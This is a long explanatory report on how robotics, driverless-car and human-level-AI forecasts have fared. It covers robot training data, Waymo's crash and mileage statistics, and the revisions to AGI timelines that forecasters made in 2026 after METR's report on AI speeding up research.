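More robots would close the gap faster. Chinese companies expect to ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026, according to City News Service. If all of them recorded useful data around the clock, they would collect 89,000 years' worth in about 17 months. If each recorded only 80 hours a year, it would take about 150 years, and much of the data would be repetitive, showing robots putting the same part into the same fixture.

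This estimate is weak because it equates an hour of reading with an hour of robot work. π0.5 could work in new homes after only 400 hours of mobile housework because it had learned much of what it knew from the web and from other robots. The experiment with 104 places also suggests that variety matters more than the number of hours. A robot may need far less than 89,000 years of data if the data cover enough different situations. Goldberg doesn't consider the gap hopeless either, and wants to use conventional engineering to make robots useful now so that they collect data while they work.

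Other researchers hope to get around the shortage with simulation or with recordings of people. Simulated robots can practise thousands of times faster than real ones, but cloth, friction and dirt are hard to simulate accurately. In the Chinese factory, the developers had to keep collecting data from the production line because of oil stains, changing light and people walking past.

Figure's home trials are the best evidence that robots can learn from human behaviour. The company says the success rate was 56% with its dataset of human behaviour and 9% without it. If that comparison is fair, data that no robot produced had a very large effect. But only Figure has checked the result, and the version without the dataset may have done worse partly because it trained on much less data overall.

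This only partly refutes Brooks. The inputs that Black and colleagues list for π0 are camera images, the instruction and joint angles, with no sense of touch, yet it learned to fold laundry with simple two-fingered grippers. That is evidence against the strongest version of his view, since many people would have called laundry a test of dexterity. But towels, beds and cushions don't require a precise grip, and a robot can squeeze a towel twice as hard as necessary without doing any harm. The Chinese robots had to handle hard metal rings, and they needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice, with repeated adjustments to the force of the grip, before they could hold them steadily. Handling buttons, keys or a full glass would be a fairer test of Brooks's position, and the video-trained robots have yet to show much success at such tasks.

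The two shortages are connected. If few robots have good touch sensors, there are few recordings of touch, and developers have little reason to build models that use it. Spending money on better hands might therefore help more than spending it on more camera recordings, at least for handling small and fragile objects.

### Forecasts that have come due

Robots are one area where the experts were too optimistic. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. π0 could fold laundry in late 2024, but it was clearly slower than a shop employee. In September 2026, Figure's robots still failed at almost half of their household tasks, which included folding towels, so the forecast was at least four years too early.

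Brooks's prediction has held up better so far. In January 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. π0.5 came fairly close in 2025, but it ran on wheels and could not have climbed steps, and three homes are too few to show that it could get around almost any home.

Recent forecasts are mostly about how many humanoids companies will sell. Bank of America projected 90,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which would require sales to almost double every year. The 2026 projection may turn out roughly right. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments had quadrupled by October. But most of the machines were in laboratories and showrooms, so sales are a poor measure of how much work robots do.

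Carmakers' plans will be a better test, because they involve specific factories. Renault intends to have ten humanoids in operation by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, although it also says human dexterity remains irreplaceable. Hyundai is waiting until 2028 to put the Atlas robot into regular use. According to volny.centrum.cz, no company has yet shown publicly that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself.

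Industry expectations have risen in some ways and fallen in others. According to City News Service, Chinese manufacturers now ask whether humanoids are worth using, rather than whether they can do a job. But in the same article, the news service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can do work such as assembling a car's wiring, which involves soft cables and small connectors.

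### How much of the progress carries over

Progress in language models has clearly helped robots understand far more of what they see and of what people ask them to do. It has helped much less with movement. RT-2 could recognize a towel but couldn't fold it, and the later gains in handling objects depended on new recordings and new ways of producing trajectories.

The training method behind reasoning models is also harder to use on a robot. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. At that rate, a three-minute chore would take 48 minutes, so a robot working day and night could get through only 30 chores a day, even with no time spent resetting the room between attempts. Some attempts would also break things, and a robot can't undo that damage the way a coding agent can undo a bad edit.

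Robots went from failing with a towel in 2023 to finishing 56% of whole chores in strangers' homes in 2026, which is rapid improvement even if Figure's number overstates how well its robots work. Robots may be improving quickly from a much lower starting point, much as METR found similar growth at very different levels in the fields it compared.

Better language models could still help by choosing what a robot should do next, but the improvement isn't automatic. When Black and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the steps for π0.5, it did worse than every other method they tried, including having the robot work without explicit steps. π0.5 did best when it chose its own steps after training on examples from people who had talked a robot through its chores. It did slightly better that way than when an expert chose the steps live. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably plan better, but it would still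 have to learn what this particular robot can reach, lift and hold.

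## Driverless cars

A driverless car is a robot with simpler controls than a humanoid, since it only has to steer, brake and accelerate. Google began working on one in 2009, so there are plenty of old forecasts to check. Most of the famous ones gave dates that were too early, whereas forecasters usually underestimated language models' test scores.

### What executives predicted

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
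|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | The public could hail Google's cars only in Phoenix by 2020 |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
| August 2016 | Ford planned robotaxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
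| October 2016 | Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration in time |
| April 2019 | Musk expected a million Teslas in 2020 that needed nobody to pay attention | Teslas still needed an attentive driver at the end of 2020 |

Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that video can teach dexterity, quoted the last prediction in 2019. By then he had been warning for over two years that driverless cars would take longer than people thought.

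Executives selling cars or raising money are a poor guide to what informed people expected. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet in 2016 that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He lost, but in *self driving car bets* he recalls that most experts and people in technology had thought the cars unlikely to be ready by then. In 2023 his median forecast for when the cars would be available in ten of the 50 largest American cities was around early 2026. That was probably close, since a single company had reached 14 cities by September 2026.

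### A bet that came due in March 2026

In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet his friend Ryan Avent $500 that, on the 16th birthday of Avent's baby daughter, someone without a driving licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. For the trip to count, according to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), it had to be legal, and the car had to be generally available, to buy or as a taxi. Nobody could help to guide it, in the car or remotely.

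Lee won the bet, but its terms were demanding. He had also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, and on that broader question Avent was closer, because people in Phoenix could hail one in 2020. The ban on remote help might have decided the bet even on a shorter route, since Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, employs remote operators, some of them in the Philippines.

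According to Lee and Avent's discussion of the result on Lee and Ball's podcast *AI Summer*, Lee was right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and rare situations slowed Waymo down more. They also compared early demonstrations of Google's cars, which had convinced people that human-level driving was near, with ChatGPT, which later convinced people that human-level intelligence was near. In both cases, wide use then depended on slower work, such as building data centres or reorganising large companies.

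### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's taxis are classed as Level 4, meaning that they drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Most automated driving systems on sale to the public are Level 2 and need an attentive driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give Waymo's own figures for miles with nobody in the driver's seat:

| City | Miles in an early year | Miles in 2024 |
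|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 (2020) | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 70,000 (2022) | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 (2023) | 5.0 million |

Waymo had driven a total of 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It must have driven about 120 million of those miles in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

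Rides grew in a similar way. Waymo reported about 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026. That month it also opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). The executives of the 2010s were wrong about the date, but the service grew quickly once it worked.

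Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. That month, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Bad luck may not fully explain the crash, because *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, although Cruise's record covered less than a million miles.

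Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, carrying only invited riders, with an employee in the passenger seat. The prediction market Polymarket did not count this as a launch because its terms excluded invite-only programmes (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla had begun running some of the Austin cars without an employee inside.

### From one city to many

A car that works in one city can take years to reach others, partly because of rare situations. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles. Waymo had about a 7% chance of encountering it in Phoenix in all of 2020. At its 2025 mileage, the fleet would encounter it about ten times a month. A small service can therefore seem finished before its engineers have seen many of the problems a large one will have. Flooding, one such problem, led Waymo to suspend its service in Atlanta, according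 to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

The acceptable failure rate is also very low. In Waymo's areas, human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or one in about 49,000 five-mile rides. A car that only matches people must therefore complete 99.998% of its rides without such a crash. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, calls improving reliability a "march of nines" because going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If each step took two years, a car that succeeded on 90% of rides would need about seven more years to match human drivers.

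One failure can also end a whole programme. Uber's ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after its own most notorious crash. American safety investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

A new city also requires new maps, new testing and often new permits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Waymo planned to start in Tokyo in 2025 with people driving its cars to collect data. Changes to the software or the vehicle require more tests, because miles driven by an older version are only limited evidence of how the new one will perform.

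A company can copy its software to another city in minutes, but it also has to buy cars with expensive sensors, then charge, clean and repair them. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, which raises the cost of each paid mile. Waymo is still adding vehicles, and its new Ojai vans became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026).

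Christiano blames the pandemic for setting back ride-hailing, and also thinks better technology would have made deployment significantly faster. His view of technology is mostly compatible with Lee's emphasis on logistics, because a car with cheaper sensors that needed less mapping and remote help would also have easier logistics.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. If a fleet has an average of λ deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without any is

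P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Take 1.25, or one death per 80 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than that, its record must be so good that a fleet with the human rate would match it by luck no more than 5% of the time. With no deaths, this requires

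n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 × 80 million = 240 million miles

Any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 5 | 840 million |

A death counts even if another driver caused it, because the human rate includes such deaths. From July 2021 to December 2024, companies reported no fatal crashes of Level 4 cars to the federal government. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 54% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, so a meaningful comparison with the human death rate has only recently become possible.

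Even a much safer car can't be expected to have a perfect record. If Waymo's cars caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, they would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing the test, which would take 13 years at the 2025 pace. A growing fleet would cover that distance sooner, but its software would change along the way. The national death rate is also an imprecise comparison for taxis on city streets, since it includes rural highways.

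Less serious crashes happen far more often, so they provide enough data much sooner. Waymo's paper *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of minor crashes.

### Waymo's crash rate

The best peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo itself. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles, with 96% fewer that involved a reported injury. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier Waymo study, over 7.1 million miles, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

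Waymo's employees wrote both papers, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged, ignoring the cost of the sensors, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

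That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks down the difference:

| | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
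| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |

Allowing for chance, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Misjudged crash descriptions could not easily explain a reduction that large. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. For misjudgment to explain the whole difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 crashes, roughly half of all the Waymo driverless crashes that they judged too minor.

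Waymo's cautious braking apparently didn't make other drivers run into its cars more often. Its cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by people, and they hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports from all the companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle.

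The injury figures probably make Waymo look somewhat safer than it is. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with no passenger in the car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone. Empty miles also affect the crash rate. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it had about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger, still clearly below 4.06.

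The IIHS study has other limits. It is a preprint, it still relies on Waymo's mileage data, and it covers four cities up to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways. It also compares Waymo's cars with the average for all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo set a higher standard in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it aimed to compare its cars with a "nominal safe driver". Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish enough mileage data.

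In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026), Zipper answered "We Don't Know". That now seems too sceptical for ordinary crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, but it is still a fair answer for deaths and for other companies' cars.

### What other robots share with cars

Robots that work among people will probably take a long time to go from a good demonstration to a dependable service. Figure's robots completed 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes, which is below the 90% needed for one nine of reliability. Companies will also have to build, repair and recover their robots wherever they operate, and rare situations will turn up only once many robots are in use. Remote operators could help robots start work earlier, as they do for Waymo, but each operator adds to the cost.

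How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how much harm its failures can do. A car at 40 miles an hour can't always stop safely when its software can't interpret a situation, and the people it might hit never agreed to take the risk. A robot folding laundry can usually stop and wait for help, and dropping a plate does little harm. Such a robot could be useful at 99% reliability, but no city would allow a driverless taxi with that failure rate. A robot that lifted frail people out of bed would need reliability closer to a car's.

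In other ways, driving is easier to automate than housework. Roads have lanes, signs and shared rules, and one map of a city serves a whole fleet, while every home has its own layout and its owners keep moving things. Road safety researchers could also use decades of police reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. Nobody keeps similar records of how often people break dishes or leave the stove on, so it will be harder to tell when a household robot has become as careful as a person.

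## How forecasts of human-level AI and self-improvement moved

Human-level AI has no agreed test, whereas Lee and Avent could settle their bet on driverless cars because they had written down what would count as winning. One forecaster may mean by the term software that can do any office job, and another a machine that can also build a model car, so their dates can be years apart even if they agree about the technology. The best evidence that opinion has changed therefore comes from people who have been answering the same question for years.

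### The same question, asked again

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not employers choose to do it.

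| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance for every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance for every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The lead-up to the question probably explains much of the gap. Before giving a date, researchers who were asked about occupations considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to go. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they were likely to give a late date.

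If the wording can move the answer by 69 years, 2047 is a poor guide to when researchers expect such machines. The change between the two surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. Both dates moved earlier. The date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. But AI Impacts also widened its survey from two conferences to six, and only about 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 replied, so the two groups of respondents may have differed.

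Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several tests, including a school exam and an old video game. In early 2022 the median forecast was in the early 2040s, and by the end of that year it had fallen to the late 2020s. In July 2026 it was August 2028. The harder question also requires a long conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Its median was around 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026.

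Although the median date moved later, the median wait shrank slightly, from about six and a half years in 2024 to just over six years in 2026. Suppose forecasters give general AI a 10% chance of arriving each year, however long they have already waited. The median wait is then always about 6.6 years, because 0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5, and each year without general AI moves the median date one year later. The drift on Metaculus is about what we'd expect if forecasters had learned almost nothing in those 19 months except that general AI hadn't arrived yet, so it needn't mean they lost confidence.

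The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, but one that does not require robots. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

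The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would see only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of such AI by 2050. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect events in the second half of the year.

### AI 2027 and its authors

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a concrete scenario gives people something to disagree with and feels more real to readers than an abstract argument.

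For mid-2025, the scenario predicted personal assistants that could order a takeaway meal but were too unreliable to catch on. It also predicted coding agents that took instructions like an employee and made substantial changes on their own. Both descriptions were fairly accurate, but the scenario's benchmark figures for mid-2025 were less so. It predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score by December was 80.9%. It predicted 65% on OSWorld, which AI had passed by December, though the tasks had largely changed.

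AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, puts the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the 23 months become 35, which moves the superhuman coder to early 2028.

The 65% is an average of very different results. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised it. AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of the predicted level and has since overtaken the prediction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the work, was at only 17%. The rest of the scenario depends on uplift, so the average overstated the scenario's accuracy on the point that matters most.

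The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The others had later medians, so the post suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

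Since then the authors have changed their dates several times and have often changed the milestone too:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which includes all white-collar work.

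| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI in 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Top-expert-dominating AI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder, earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 |
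| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected their forecasting model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

The dates began to move earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that they switched to METR's expanded task suite, added new models, and shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimate went from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

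That last change alone brings the date forward by about six months, since a threefold difference is about 1.6 doublings of four months each. The effect is smaller if the doublings speed up. So part of the shift came from Kokotajlo's opinion of how good AI needs to be, and part from METR's change of tasks, which had made the recent trend look steeper.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted an alternative to the time horizon, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. Their favourite replacement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. For an uplift of 1.5, that quantity is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which is an uplift of 5. Uplift is closer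 to what they want to predict, but harder to measure than a test score. Their dates became only slightly earlier.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

Human-level AI and a sharp acceleration of AI research are separate events, and few forecasters have given probabilities for the second under a precise definition. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

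The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts gains from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model used twice as much compute as its predecessor, and its algorithms needed half as much compute to get the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
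| Each of four extreme social outcomes | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The superforecasters and experts would nearly agree about acceleration if AI could do a month of open-ended research. Almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' median barely changed, which is odd because such an AI would be strong evidence that research can be automated. But a median of eight people can stay the same even if several of them change their minds. Neither group thought a superhuman result on RE-Bench's day-long problems would be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027.

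The larger disagreement was about what acceleration would do to the world. The extreme outcomes included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how likely these outcomes were when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap between the two groups remained. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level. Many superforecasters doubted that this would change energy use so quickly, because of physical limits and because people would intervene.

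METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't settle the question. The two-year period has to start by the beginning of 2027 to end before 2029. If the pace is twice the old rate at the start of 2027 and rises steadily, it has to reach four times the old rate by the end of 2028 to average three times over the period. The finding also covers only one company, and it compares that company's pace with 2024 and 2025 instead of 2018 to 2024.

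The sample was only 18 people and far from typical of AI researchers. METR chose the eight experts for their experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, and one of them had a doctorate in computer science. The questions were precise enough to ask again, and new answers from the same people would show how much the events of 2026 changed their minds.

### Who moved after METR's report

Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their dates within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development very much, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

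They used the new evidence to estimate in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating from the recent pace gave July or September 2027, from Anthropic's figures on automated work late 2027, and from what staff say about their own productivity mid-2028. They got the earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of their forecasting model in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7 in November. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because AI's help grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

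Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made one of the clearest reversals. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. That November, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. According to Zvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that he now says he was seriously wrong and that METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years.

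His colleague Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez doesn't give Shlegeris's earlier figure, so it's unclear how much his estimate changed. She also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast, partly because of METR and in large part because of AI's results in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has a similar view. Christiano (2026), in *One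 of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two.

Others changed their forecasts little or not at all. Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because he had already concluded that AI research was speeding up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat the fastest case as the expected one. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a less dramatic reading of the public test scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and after allowing for a one-off jump, Ord found that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4.

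Naam published his criticism two weeks after METR's report and was not persuaded that superintelligence is imminent. OpenAI's research supports some of his doubts. It found only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's models on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The forecasters who changed their forecasts the most relied heavily on data from Anthropic, and the closest comparison with another company doesn't show the same thing.

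### Are earlier dates evidence of anything?

Many of the forecasters who moved their dates earlier had read the same report, with most of the important evidence redacted. They also talk to one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post on METR's findings, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*. Cotra and Christiano are married, as Mother Jones points out. None of this makes them wrong, but their agreement adds much less to METR's report than it would if they had studied the question separately. Tadepalli adds more than most because he did a separate check and expected the opposite result.

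The methods behind the new date for a superhuman AI researcher also overlap, because METR's estimate of the speed-up, the survey of staff productivity and the figures on automation are all about Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or was catching up with its rivals, most of these methods could be wrong for the same reason.

It's also hard to see how one report alone could justify such a large shift. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a chance below 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. To make the odds even, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely to appear if the speed-up was that large than if it was smaller. The public evidence isn't nearly that strong, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times. Someone who now accepts 1.7 must either trust the redacted evidence heavily or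 have already doubted the 4%. Doubting it was reasonable, and Lifland and colleagues are now looking for what their model got wrong.

Changes of definition make the movement harder to measure. In the table of the authors' dates, Lifland appears to go from 2035 to 2030 between late 2025 and August 2026, but 2035 was for AI that beats experts at virtually everything and 2030 was for an AI researcher. The fall from 2030 to 2027 is a fair comparison because both dates are for the same milestone. Cotra also changed her milestone during the year. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast was for when firing all the human staff would slow a company by 25% or less. She now asks when a company would be better off losing its human technical staff than its AI agents. She thinks the two would happen at about the same time, but that is another judgement.

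The choice of forecasters matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 a few months before *AI 2027* gave a date of 2027. Their definitions differ, but that can hardly account for the 23-year gap. People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. Those who read METR's report and kept the same date had less reason to write about it, so a list of published revisions will contain too many people who changed their minds.

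Forecasters may also be overreacting to the latest news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a video about why many experts had moved their expected dates for AGI later over the past year. By the time the host published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later. Coding agents improved in those two months, but probably by less than his change of opinion suggests.

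Some of this volatility comes from extrapolation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an example, which it treats as only weak evidence. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. By the spring of 2026, according to Todd, revenue was growing at an annualised eightfold rate. Applied to the same $20 billion, that rate gives a date of early 2030, so a few months of faster growth move the forecast almost two years earlier.

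Estimates of uplift, meaning AI's effect on the pace of research, changed even more. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project put uplift at 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and by November the estimate was five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably became much more useful to researchers during that time. But the first estimate relied on weak public evidence and the second mostly on METR's report, so some of the change is likely due to differences in measurement.

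Zvi argues that many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. A late change of mind can still be sensible, but if he is right, the sudden shift reflects when people started to believe the companies more than how much AI changed that month.

Some of these forecasts will be easy to check. Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, and the revised *AI 2027* forecast gives the end of that year as its new date for a superhuman AI researcher. But the *AI 2027* forecast makes an exception for a substantial slowdown by AI companies in 2027, and OpenAI has already paused some of its training. If the companies do slow down that much, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher won't show that the forecast was wrong.
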